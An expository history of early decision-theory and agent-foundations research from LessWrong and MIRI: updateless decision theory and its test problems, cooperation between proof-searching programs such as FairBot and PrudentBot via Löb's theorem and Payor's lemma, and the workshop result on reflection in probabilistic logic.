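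The longest argument was about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dai imagined two people who each build an AI. The AIs first face problems like Newcomb's and then play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other without seeing each other's code. Dai thought both builders would want their AIs to defect, and so would have to reject Yudkowsky's theory or add an exception to it. Yudkowsky answered that no exception was necessary, because an agent following his theory would defect anyway unless its choice was sufficiently connected to the other agent's. He added that Dai was already assuming such a connection by predicting that nearly everyone would reason their way to defection. Dai replied that someone who secretly built a defector in a world of cooperators would beat them all.

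Dai then set out his argument in eleven numbered steps. One commenter agreed with steps three to nine. Another rejected step four, under which followers of timeless decision theory should cooperate in groups where enough people follow it, and was unsure that "switching" to the theory meant anything definite. The numbering showed exactly where they disagreed but didn't settle anything. After about a hundred comments, one participant complained that the problem "just won't stay solved" and argued that this was the reason to formalise things.

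Dai had suggested another rule along the way, which he called "exceptionless". Given unlimited time, the AI's creator could write a giant table listing the best output for every possible input. Under this rule, the AI should work out what that table would contain and return the entry for its input, X. This rule chooses all the outputs together, whereas the rule in his post chose them one at a time. Dai treated the two as separate ideas and asked how they were related. Six months later he found a problem where the difference mattered.

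### Two copies and two buttons

In February 2010 Dai reported what he called a bug. In his example, Omega tells you that it has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2, and that you are number 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently they get $10 each, and otherwise they get nothing.

Under the original rule, copy 1 has to work out what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it concludes that copy 2 would also choose A, then by symmetry choosing B would imply that copy 2 chooses B, and both options look worthless. If it concludes that copy 2 would choose the opposite, both options look as if they will earn $10. Either way, copy 1 is indifferent, so it might as well choose A. But copy 2 runs the same code and reasons the same way, so it also chooses A, and they get nothing.

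Dai corrected this by setting the input aside and comparing complete plans, of which there are four here, each giving an output for every input.

| Output for copy 1 | Output for copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two plans are tied, but both copies break the tie in the same way because they run the same code. If that gives them the third plan, copy 1 looks up its own number and chooses A, and copy 2 chooses B. In McAllister's notation, a plan is a function f from inputs to outputs, and the agent looks for the f with the highest value of

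EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

The agent then returns f(X), the output that its plan f assigns to the input X. The choice of plan doesn't depend on the input, so the agent can choose it once and look up the answer each time. Dai called this version UDT1.1 and the original UDT1.

Copies of an agent can fail to coordinate even when they should act alike. In an example on LessWrong's reference page, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. If a UDT1 agent starts out expecting its other self to take $10, it may take $10 as well. A UDT1.1 agent compares plans that cover both coin results, so it always gets the $20.

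The fault may have been in M rather than in the rule. Suppose that for copy 1, M assigns A an expected $10 and B nothing, and for copy 2 it does the reverse. The original rule then works. One commenter defended UDT1 this way, and another called it cheating, because whoever picks that M has already solved the problem by hand. I think the second commenter's point is hard to refute, but nobody could prove it while M was undefined.

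Dai concluded that if logical connections between choices weren't enough to make an agent coordinate with its own copy, they probably wouldn't be enough to lead agents with different preferences to a fair outcome.

Soares and Fallenstein later separated two ideas in the corrected theory and showed why an agent needs both. They imagined a researcher who can plant a virus that will cost an AI $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher would also lose $150 million, and so plants the virus only when confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is in place, paying costs the AI less than refusing. But an AI with a policy of refusing never faces the virus, so an AI does better by choosing policies than by choosing individual acts. The philosopher David Gauthier had advocated choosing by policy in 1994.

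Now suppose the researcher makes the prediction by studying a stolen copy of the AI's original code. A causal agent that chooses between policies still pays, because it treats the copy's behaviour as independent of its own. To refuse, it must also recognise that the copy is running the same computation and will reach the same answer, an idea Dai and Yudkowsky shared.

### Agent simulates predictor

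Drescher proposed a harder case, "agent simulates predictor", to the private decision theory list in April 2010, according to Timelines Wiki. Slepnev brought the problem to LessWrong in May 2011. It is Newcomb's problem, except that the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor's code and find out whether the opaque box is full, while the predictor can only reason about the agent's code in general terms.

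An agent that does this will see that both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whatever the prediction was, and will take both. The predictor can work this out without simulating anything, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't look ahead might have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

UDT1.1 was supposed to prevent this, because an agent that picks its policy in advance should pick one-boxing. But UDT1.1 sets aside only what the agent observes, and here the agent calculates the prediction instead of observing it. By the time it compares its policies, it already knows what is in the box.

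*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015), a post on MIRI's research forum, made this precise with agents that search for proofs. The agent goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the current one. One side reasons in PA and the other in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that everything PA proves is true.

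The agent succeeds if it searches for proofs in ZFC up to a length limit and the predictor searches for proofs in PA without a limit. The agent can then prove that the predictor will fill the box exactly when the agent takes one box, and therefore that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. It can't prove that any action leads to more, so it takes one box.

Swapping the two systems reverses the result. The predictor's search is now limited, so the agent can follow it to the end inside PA. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both leads to $1,000. The agent takes both boxes either way. The predictor has a short proof of this, so the box stays empty. A commenter pointed out that the agent in this case can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes may be the right decision. Slepnev noticed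 that the failure case closely resembled one in his 2011 post. The poster agreed, having quoted from that post without reading its second half.

Soares and Fallenstein described a version that more closely resembles bargaining. A person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person knows only that the agent is an excellent predictor, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, which is the best it can do against a 9. Its skill at prediction therefore leaves it with $1, while the person gets $9.

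Contributors disagreed about whether these are reasonable tests. Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent chooses, but in Drescher's problem the result also depends on how the agent makes that choice. Slepnev doubted that this was fair in spirit. Dai thought it didn't matter much, since real bargaining has the same feature and an AI would have to cope with it.

### Framing a theory and proving a statement

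On LessWrong, a good counterexample changed the theory, and people then had to check whether their earlier claims still applied. In the Polymath project, participants who found a mistake had to abandon an argument, but they were still trying to prove the same theorem. Their tables of small cases would have remained correct even if the main strategy had failed.

The test cases served some of the purposes of a theorem statement. They suited online threads because anyone could invent one in a few sentences or work out what a proposed rule would do in it. With Dai's button problem, a reader could check both the failure and the repair in a few minutes. But a test case is only useful if people agree on the right answer. In the button problem, everyone agrees that $10 is better than nothing. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays ends up $100 poorer than the one that refuses. Whether it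 did well depends on whether you judge it before or after the coin toss, and people disagree about which is correct.

The other difference was that Polymath's participants shared a vocabulary from the start, while much of the long argument under Dai's post was about what timeless decision theory was. Nearly two years passed before McAllister wrote out Dai's rules as definitions, in a three-page note that he called a more pedantic version of the original posts.

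By then Dai had moved on to UDT2, which he proposed on the private list in 2011. According to Timelines Wiki, the earliest public description of the idea was a September 2013 post by Slepnev. UDT2 still had no exact definition in 2017, when Abram Demski published *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. His proposal uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor for a short time, picks a policy using the rough probabilities it has so far, and then lets the policy use the results of a much longer run. In Drescher's problem, the agent picks its policy before it can calculate the prediction, so it can still see that one-boxing agents get the million.

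The method works only if the agent stops to choose late enough to have sensible beliefs but early enough not to know what is in the box. Demski had no principled way to set this time and called the method a "dirty trick", but he thought it worth having because it handled more problems than any other trick he knew. When Christiano asked how it differed from UDT2, Demski first answered that his version could be defined precisely. In a much later comment, Martín Soto argued that no general method could find the right moment, because the agent would need to know in advance which information it was better off without.

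Contributors were still revising the theory in 2025 and 2026, judging by the posts listed on LessWrong's reference page. The most upvoted post on the page is Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, which he wrote in 2023, fourteen years after his original proposal.

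## From a forum puzzle to a theorem: programs that cooperate by proof

While Dai and others were still revising updateless decision theory, another strand of the LessWrong discussion produced a theorem about a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. According to the theorem, two programs written by strangers can both cooperate, each because it has found a proof that the other will. Slepnev posed the problem on LessWrong in 2010 with a tentative proof, and a group at a MIRI workshop built on this work in April 2013.

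### Why exact copies aren't enough

Economists had known since the 1980s that one way to get cooperation is to write a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The LessWrong contributors came to call it CliqueBot. If your opponent submits CliqueBot, then with the payoffs used earlier you get 3 by submitting it too and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Neither player gains by switching, so a pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium, a stable pair of strategies in a game between programs that read each other's code.

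CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee came up with this program independently, but Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee gave his as a formula in the theory of computable functions. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) points out that the two versions would have defected against each other. Even an added comment would break the match, according to *Modal combat*, an explanatory article on Arbital, a site for mathematics and alignment. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of approved opponents, but would have to anticipate every program worth cooperating with.

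### The puzzle

Slepnev (2010), in *AI cooperation in practice*, wanted a method of cooperation that could work even between an AI built by humans and one built by aliens. He began with an easier puzzle about a single program, A, that knows its own source code. A checks every possible proof up to some enormous length. If it finds a proof that A returns 1, it returns 1; otherwise it returns 0. The puzzle is to work out which value A returns.

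A returns 1 if its length limit is high enough, although either answer looks consistent at first. Let P be the statement "A returns 1". The code makes A return 1 if it finds a proof of P, and this is provable in PA from the code, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, and A finds a proof within its limit.

Löb's theorem applies only if PA can prove □P → P; it isn't enough for the implication to be true. Slepnev explained this to a reader who had noticed that "if A provably returns 1, then A returns 1" is true of every program. PA can prove it about A because A is written to return 1 when it finds a proof. If A also looked for proofs that it returned something else, the implication would be much harder to prove in PA, and perhaps impossible.

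The harder puzzle has two programs, A and B. Each searches for a proof that A and B return the same value. It returns 1 if it finds a proof and 0 otherwise. If 1 means "cooperate", this formalizes a strategy Yudkowsky had proposed, to cooperate if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do.

Suppose for simplicity that both programs search for proofs in PA, and let E be the statement that they return the same value. If PA proves E, both programs find the proof and return 1, which makes E true. PA can verify this from the code, so it proves □E → E. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves E, so both programs return 1. Slepnev also allowed the programs to use different proof systems and different length limits, which requires a more careful argument.

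Slepnev had been studying the logic for only four days, and he warned readers that the proof was "probably wrong or incomplete". He hoped another reader would find the correct answers if his own were wrong. His post followed the Polymath rules more closely than Dai's polished one had. At Nesov's request he moved the proofs to LessWrong's wiki, and thanked the readers who had checked them.

The thread also went beyond the original question. Nesov suggested a simpler program that looks for a proof that both players cooperate. He then proposed an improved version to deal with "cooperating rocks", opponents that cooperate whatever you do. It would first look for a proof that it defects while the opponent cooperates, and would look for a proof of mutual cooperation only if that failed. A reader pointed out that to show that two such programs cooperate, PA would have to prove that their first searches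 fail, and PA generally can't prove that something has no proof. Another commenter suggested letting the second search use a stronger system, with an extra axiom stating that the first search had failed. The workshop group later used a stronger system too, but for a different one of its program's two searches.

### From the puzzle to a draft

Contributors kept working on programs of this kind in public for the next two years. Barasz and colleagues later gave LessWrong readers a reading list that included posts by Slepnev, Nesov, LaVictoire and a contributor called Nisan. Slepnev described a version of updateless decision theory that uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. In February 2012 Nisan posted about formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision-making agents, and the preprint from the workshop also treats agents as formulas.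 That spring LaVictoire published a long series comparing decision theories. Slepnev returned to cooperation by proof at the end of May.

By then he was drafting a paper, "Self-referential algorithms for cooperation in one-shot games", and he posted sections of it on LessWrong for correction. To state precisely that this kind of cooperation survives small changes to the code, he defined a class of programs. A program belongs to the class if it never cooperates with a defector and if a formal system can prove, within a set length, that the program cooperates with any opponent that provably makes the same move. Any two programs in the class cooperate with each other, even if their code looks very different.

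Slepnev never published the draft, but Barasz and colleagues reproduced its main proof with his permission and called the program FairBot. FairBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when it finds a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with it. It is "unexploitable", meaning that no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, it has found a proof that the opponent cooperates too, so the opponent will do so as long as everything PA proves is true.

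When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem equally consistent. To show what happens when different people write the two programs, let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves each of the following.

1. □A → B, because FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates with it. For the same reason, □B → A.
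2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), by combining the two parts of step 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from steps 3 and 2.
5. A and B, from step 4 by Löb's theorem.

Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The argument doesn't work for mutual defection because FairBot defects only when its search fails. To prove that FairBot 1 defects, PA would have to prove that B has no proof. That proof would also show that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including B. By Gödel's result, PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

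The proof depends only on how the programs behave, so one FairBot could be written in BASIC and the other as a formula. They can also use different axioms. Barasz and colleagues noted that a FairBot using PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent will still cooperate with one using PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, because both systems include every theorem of PA and the five steps need nothing more. Critch (2016) later proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources.

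FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, while the program in Slepnev's puzzle looks for a proof that the two players make the same move. When a reader asked about a program of the second kind in the comments under the announcement by Barasz and colleagues, another commenter showed that it behaves identically to FairBot.

Suppose the puzzle program cooperates. Then PA proves that P and Q are equivalent. PA can also confirm that the search succeeded, so it proves P and therefore Q, and FairBot would cooperate too. Now suppose instead that PA proves Q. Proving that P and Q are equivalent is then the same as proving P, so the puzzle program cooperates exactly when PA proves P. By Löb's theorem, it cooperates.

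### The workshop

Mihaly Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky took up the problem in April 2013 at MIRI's second Workshop on Probability and Reflection, in Berkeley. It was one of three projects to come out of the workshop. LaVictoire announced the preprint on LessWrong on 7 June.

Researchers wanted to fix a shortcoming in FairBot, which cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Peano arithmetic easily proves that CooperateBot will cooperate with FairBot, so FairBot cooperates too and gets a payoff of 3, when it could have defected and got 5.

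Barasz and colleagues used a deliberately silly example to argue against cooperating with CooperateBot out of decency. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and risk infecting other people. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, which might start an outbreak there, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks you should infect your friends in return for its cooperation. Many things can be described as players even though nothing they do depends on predicting you. If you care about the other player's welfare, that belongs in your payoffs, and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

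The group studied "modal agents", a family of programs that includes FairBot. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about its opponent's moves, either against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. CliqueBot is not a modal agent because its move depends on the text of its opponent's code. If two programs provably make the same moves against every opponent, every modal agent makes the same move against both.

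You can write a modal agent as a formula in provability logic, where □ means "it is provable that". For example, FairBot cooperates with X if and only if □(X cooperates with FairBot). The formulas for any two modal agents determine a single outcome, which an algorithm can find without searching for proofs.

You can work out small cases by hand using levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where □S counts as true at a level if S is true at every lower level. Level 0 has nothing below it, so every boxed statement is true there, just as PA would prove everything if it were inconsistent. You work upwards until the answers stop changing, and those final answers are the correct ones.

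| Statement | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with FairBot | True | True | True |
| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | True | False | False |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if □(DefectBot cooperates). This condition is false at level 1 because DefectBot doesn't cooperate at level 0. The level where an answer settles also shows how strong a system you need to prove it. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA can prove that two FairBots cooperate, but proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires PA+1.

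Barasz and Herreshoff wrote a Haskell program that works out these matches automatically. LaVictoire had already described a candidate to replace FairBot, an agent called Masquerade, on LessWrong. Masquerade was unexploitable and took advantage of CooperateBot, but it failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. According to the announcement by Barasz and colleagues, the group found nothing better until they had the match program.

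The forum had supplied the problem, FairBot with its proof, and the aim of exploiting opponents that always cooperate. The workshop group developed the general theory of modal agents and the match program, then found a better agent. They did this in person, so the public record shows the order of events but not the ideas they tried and dropped. By contrast, anyone can look up the numbered comment from the first Polymath project in which Gowers was to explain what he had "got".

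### PrudentBot

The group called its new agent PrudentBot. It cooperates with an opponent X if both of these hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The second test rules out opponents that cooperate with everyone. CooperateBot fails it, so PrudentBot defects and gets 5.

PrudentBot needs PA+1 for the second test because FairBot and PrudentBot itself would fail it in PA. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, but to conclude that there is no PA proof of the opposite, PA would also have to prove its own consistency. PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot defects. The same reasoning applies when PrudentBot plays DefectBot. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect even against a copy of itself.

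When PrudentBot plays FairBot, the second test succeeds. PA can confirm this by checking the PA+1 proof, which is a finite string. That leaves only the first test, so PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates if and only if □(FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot). FairBot cooperates if and only if □(PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot). These are the same two conditions as in step 1 of the FairBot proof, and the remaining steps show that both cooperate. The same argument works for two PrudentBots.

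The table gives the results of all the matches. In each cell, the first letter and first number are the move and payoff of the program named on the left.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C: 3, 3 | C, D: 0, 5 | C, C: 3, 3 | C, D: 0, 5 |
| **DefectBot** | D, C: 5, 0 | D, D: 1, 1 | D, D: 1, 1 | D, D: 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | C, C: 3, 3 | D, D: 1, 1 | C, C: 3, 3 | C, C: 3, 3 |
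| **PrudentBot** | D, C: 5, 0 | D, D: 1, 1 | C, C: 3, 3 | C, C: 3, 3 |

Against one opponent of each kind, CooperateBot scores 6 in total, DefectBot 8, FairBot 10 and PrudentBot 12. PrudentBot's whole advantage over FairBot comes from the match with CooperateBot.

The test against DefectBot is needed because a modal agent must check how its opponent acts toward some third program if it is to provably cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a modal agent X considers only how its opponent acts toward X, and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then X must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Since PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot's search succeeds and FairBot cooperates with X. CooperateBot provably cooperates with X too. X has no other information about the two opponents, so it must treat them the same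 way. This theorem ruled out several simpler replacements for PrudentBot that readers suggested under the announcement.

One reader there asked whether two PrudentBots would cooperate if they used systems of different strength. LaVictoire first answered yes and then corrected himself. They cooperate if and only if each one's second system can prove that the other's first system is consistent. A PrudentBot using PA and PA+1 therefore won't cooperate with one using PA+1 and PA+2, because PA+1 can't prove its own consistency. LaVictoire said he would submit a version that kept PA for the first test and used something like PA+100 for the second. This version cooperates with more PrudentBots and is no easier to exploit.

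### Why there is no best program

PrudentBot does better than FairBot in the table, but nobody has found a useful sense in which it is the best modal agent. No program can be best against every possible opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X.

Restricting the opponents to modal agents doesn't solve this. Barasz and colleagues introduced TrollBot, which cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot therefore cooperates with CooperateBot but not with PrudentBot. Whenever two modal agents behave differently towards some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

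A reader of the announcement by Barasz and colleagues added the example of UnfairBot, which cooperates with you if and only if PA proves that you defect against it. No modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate. At level 0 every boxed statement is true, so a modal agent makes the same move there against everyone. But FairBot cooperates only with an agent that provably cooperates with it, which requires cooperating at every level, including level 0, while UnfairBot requires defection at level 0.

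Which program does best depends on which opponents you expect to meet. Perhaps nobody would actually write TrollBot or UnfairBot, and LaVictoire made much the same point about the agents that PrudentBot handles badly, but another reader gave a more natural example. In this family of programs, level 0 is CooperateBot, and each later program simulates how its opponent plays against the previous level and copies that move. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, and mutual defection continues at every later level. An agent that defected against CooperateBot but cooperated with the rest would lose only to level 1 and get mutual cooperation from all the later programs. LaVictoire was content with PrudentBot's behaviour here, unless he had reason to expect more of these copying programs than CooperateBots.

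Modal agents have other limits. JustBot cooperates with you if and only if PA proves that you cooperate with FairBot, so how you treat JustBot doesn't affect its move. You could exploit it with a program that recognises FairBot's exact code and cooperates only with that. A modal agent can't do this, because JustBot and FairBot make the same moves against everyone. Modal agents also have trouble with WaitFairBot, a version of FairBot that defects at every level up to some number K. If K is high enough, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with WaitFairBot.

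Barasz and colleagues left open whether some weaker definition of "best" would work. A later commenter on Arbital's article doubted that any useful definition exists, and described modal agents as a way to illustrate some basic ideas and no longer an essential part of MIRI's research. By then MIRI had turned to logical inductors, the algorithms Demski later used to choose policies. According to *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a forum post about a replacement for FairBot's method, the change partly removed the Löbian obstacle to self-trust but also meant giving up cooperation through Löb's theorem.

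### Payor's lemma

The FairBot proof relies mainly on Löb's theorem, whose own proof depends on a sentence S equivalent to □S → A. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), a paper on games between programs that read each other's code, includes a conjecture that a self-referential proof can establish Löb's theorem without such a sentence. The following year, Critch posted a different way to avoid S, using a result named after James Payor.

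Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. The lemma is that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. The proof is short:

1. PA proves x → (□x → x), because if x is true, then anything implies it.
2. Putting this under the box gives □x → □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, PA proves □(□x → x) → x.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □x → x.
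5. Since PA has proved step 4, it also proves □(□x → x).
6. Steps 5 and 3 give x.

Critch read □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if the group provably cooperates, it does cooperate. Each member cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy. When every member follows this rule, the assumption in step 3 holds, so everyone cooperates.

The proof of Payor's lemma does not use the diagonal lemma, and it needs only the first two of the three facts about the box used to prove Löb's theorem. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, another forum post, points out that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, including many where Löb's theorem fails.

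A commenter under Critch's earlier post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, gave an even shorter argument using possible worlds, where □x is true in a world if x is true in every world visible from it. Suppose the members follow the rule and x is false in some world. Then that world can see a second world in which □x is true but x is false. Since x is false in the second world, the rule means that it can also see a world where x is false, which contradicts □x being true in the second world.

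FairBot's code gives □x → x, but the lemma needs the stronger assumption in step 3. The lemma is therefore not a shorter proof about FairBot, and using it requires changing what the programs look for. In PA, this change doesn't affect how they play. Löb's theorem, carried out inside PA, shows that the group is provably trustworthy exactly when it provably cooperates, so a program that follows Critch's rule makes the same moves as FairBot.

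The approaches based on Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma could differ for programs that use probabilities. *Comparing Payor & Löb* raises the same difficulty that LaVictoire had found with PrudentBots of different strength. If you are nearly certain that two proof systems are both reliable, it shouldn't matter much which one you use, but with Löb's theorem the choice can decide whether the players cooperate. As of May 2026, LessWrong's reference page *Payor's Lemma* still described a probabilistic version as a possibility. If that version works, programs could cooperate this way while uncertain about each other.

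## Private lists, workshops and members-only forums

MIRI chose the people who found PrudentBot, and from 2010 onwards much of the work in agent foundations took place in venues closed to outsiders. LessWrong stayed open to anybody with an account, but by 2013 researchers were posting results there that they had found elsewhere and asking readers to check them.

### Who could take part

| Venue | Started | Who could contribute | What outsiders could see |
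|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory list | By April 2010 | Members of the list | Whatever members reposted |
| MIRI's workshops | November 2012 | People MIRI invited | Drafts and write-ups afterwards |
| Agent Foundations Forum | November 2014 | Invited writers, joined by outside contributors from March 2015 | All posts |
| Alignment Forum | July 2018 | 50 to 100 members at first | All posts, with open comments on LessWrong |

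The decision theory list has left the thinnest public record. Contributors sometimes called it the SIAI list, after the initials of MIRI's old name, although one member remarked that Yudkowsky wasn't taking part. The list sometimes hindered public discussion. When someone asked a contributor to elaborate on a claim in a LessWrong argument about updateless decision theory, the contributor pointed to a discussion of "ambient dependence" on the list, which outside readers could not look up, and added that the current version of the idea was not written up anywhere.

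MIRI's workshops were small by design. Yudkowsky had told a LessWrong reader that he wanted a very small group of mathematics and programming olympiad contestants, other young stars and a few experienced ones, and that he would not find them through a job advertisement. According to MIRI, four people took part in the first workshop, from 11 to 18 November 2012: Yudkowsky, Christiano, and two Google employees, Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff. For the second, in April 2013, MIRI invited eight more people for the first nine days and reserved the remaining thirteen days for the original four. The newcomers came from Oxford, Vienna, Madison, Stanford and Berkeley. Some of them, including Fallenstein and LaVictoire, had already written about these problems on LessWrong, so posting on the open site was also a way to get noticed.

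After that, the same people tended to come back. MIRI (2014) said that everyone at the seventh workshop, in May 2014, had attended earlier ones. MIRI's *Research Workshops* dates the ninth to November 2016. By then MIRI was also running workshops for people with a background in machine learning.

MIRI wanted a forum free of LessWrong's other topics. It ran the Agent Foundations Forum for several months before announcing it, and six people wrote the eight posts that MIRI then selected for new readers. The Alignment Forum began with many more members, about as many as commented on one of the smaller Polymath projects.

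### A week on the definition of truth

Christiano came to the first workshop with an idea that he hoped would help with the Löbian obstacle, which keeps an agent from trusting a successor that reasons the way it does. A reasoner can't contain a correct account of which of its own statements are true, but Christiano thought it might contain an almost exact account of the probabilities it assigns to them.

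The negative half of this is a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s. If a language can express arithmetic and has a predicate "True" that is right about every sentence in the language, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction. Logicians usually respond by defining truth for a language only in a richer language, or by leaving some sentences neither true nor false. In the excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, Christiano and his three co-authors objected that the second response leaves too much undefined, including many self-referential sentences that people have good reasons to use.

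They gave every sentence a probability instead. One way to do this is to spread a total weight of 1 over a collection of possible worlds, each of which makes every sentence either true or false, and let P(φ), the probability of a sentence φ, be the total weight of the worlds where φ is true. An assignment of probabilities is "coherent" if it can be produced this way. Tautologies then get 1, contradictions get 0, and P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

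Next they added a symbol for P to the language, so that sentences could mention probabilities, including their own. Coherence alone doesn't make the symbol match the function. A coherent P could give some sentence probability 1 and also give probability 1 to the claim that the sentence's probability is 0. The reflection principle is there to prevent this. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

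if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The condition is a fact about the function P, and the words in quotation marks are a sentence of the language. So if P gives a sentence probability 0.7, it must give probability 1 to the claim that the sentence's probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71.

Now let G be the sentence "my probability is below one half".

1. Suppose P(G) is below 1/2. By the reflection principle, the claim that P(G) is below 1/2 has probability 1. But that claim is G, so P(G) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.
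2. Suppose P(G) is above 1/2. The claim that P(G) is above 1/2 then has probability 1. That claim contradicts G, so P(G) is 0, which is again a contradiction.
3. P(G) is therefore exactly 1/2.

There is no third contradiction, because the principle covers only open intervals. P assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(G) is between 0.499 and 0.501, and to the same claim with any tighter bounds around 1/2. But it does not assign probability 1 to P(G) being exactly 1/2, or to P(G) being very slightly less.

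This tiny error is necessary because no P can satisfy both the principle and its reverse. Under the reverse, whenever P is certain that a sentence's probability lies in some interval, it does lie there. Take the sentence "my probability is below 1". If its probability is below 1, the original principle makes it 1. If its probability is 1, the reversed principle makes it less than 1.

The remaining step was to show that some P satisfies the one-way principle for all sentences at once. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a LessWrong post from later in 2013, sketches the argument. It starts with any coherent P that is certain of the axioms in use, and takes the list of all true statements of the form "a < P(φ) < b" about that P. Each P then has a corresponding collection, made up of all the coherent assignments that are certain of everything on its list. The goal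 is to find a P that belongs to its own collection. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists if the space of assignments and the collections have the right geometric properties, which the authors checked.

Kakutani's theorem shows that such a P exists but gives no procedure for finding it. No other proof could have supplied one, because P gives every theorem of PA probability 1 and every statement that PA refutes probability 0. As a LessWrong commenter pointed out, no program that always finishes can even give all the theorems probabilities above 1/2 and all the refuted statements probabilities below 1/2.

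Yudkowsky described how the group reached its result in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), the LessWrong post that introduced the draft. They spent the week proving that one version of Christiano's idea after another couldn't work or wouldn't help a self-modifying AI. A day after the workshop was due to end, they had a version that seemed like it might do both. Yudkowsky thought they would have stopped at another batch of impossibility results if they hadn't hoped for a positive answer. Four months after the workshop, a commenter remembered the breakthrough as coming on the last scheduled day, when only Christiano and Herreshoff still had the energy to come in. Yudkowsky disagreed about the day and thought Barasz had been there too.

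The same workshop produced a second idea, a probabilistic set theory in which every property defines a set. Mathematicians had to give this up in ordinary set theory because of Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. In the probabilistic version, that set could be a member of itself with probability 1/2. MIRI announced a paper on this, but when a reader of the LessWrong thread asked what had happened to the idea, nobody answered.

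### The draft in public

MIRI released the draft in March 2013 and asked for feedback on LessWrong, where the thread reached 168 comments. A reader posting as tickli made the most important correction, noticing that the main theorem was trivial as stated. It required the reflection principle only for sentences of the original language, which can't mention P, so a P that took only the values 0 and 1 could satisfy it. Christiano agreed at once. The proof covered the extended language, L′, but the statement of the theorem was missing the prime mark and so referred to the original language, L. Fallenstein observed that everyone else seemed to have missed the error.

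Other readers worked on the proof. One noted that the usual form of Kakutani's theorem applies only to finite-dimensional spaces, while the proof uses an infinite-dimensional one. Nisan had already found a version that covers infinite-dimensional spaces in a textbook. Fallenstein suggested a cleaner argument for one step, which Christiano adopted, and pointed out that the paper's theorem didn't allow the axioms of set theory to mention P. Christiano first misunderstood the point, then conceded it and said he had no time to change the paper.

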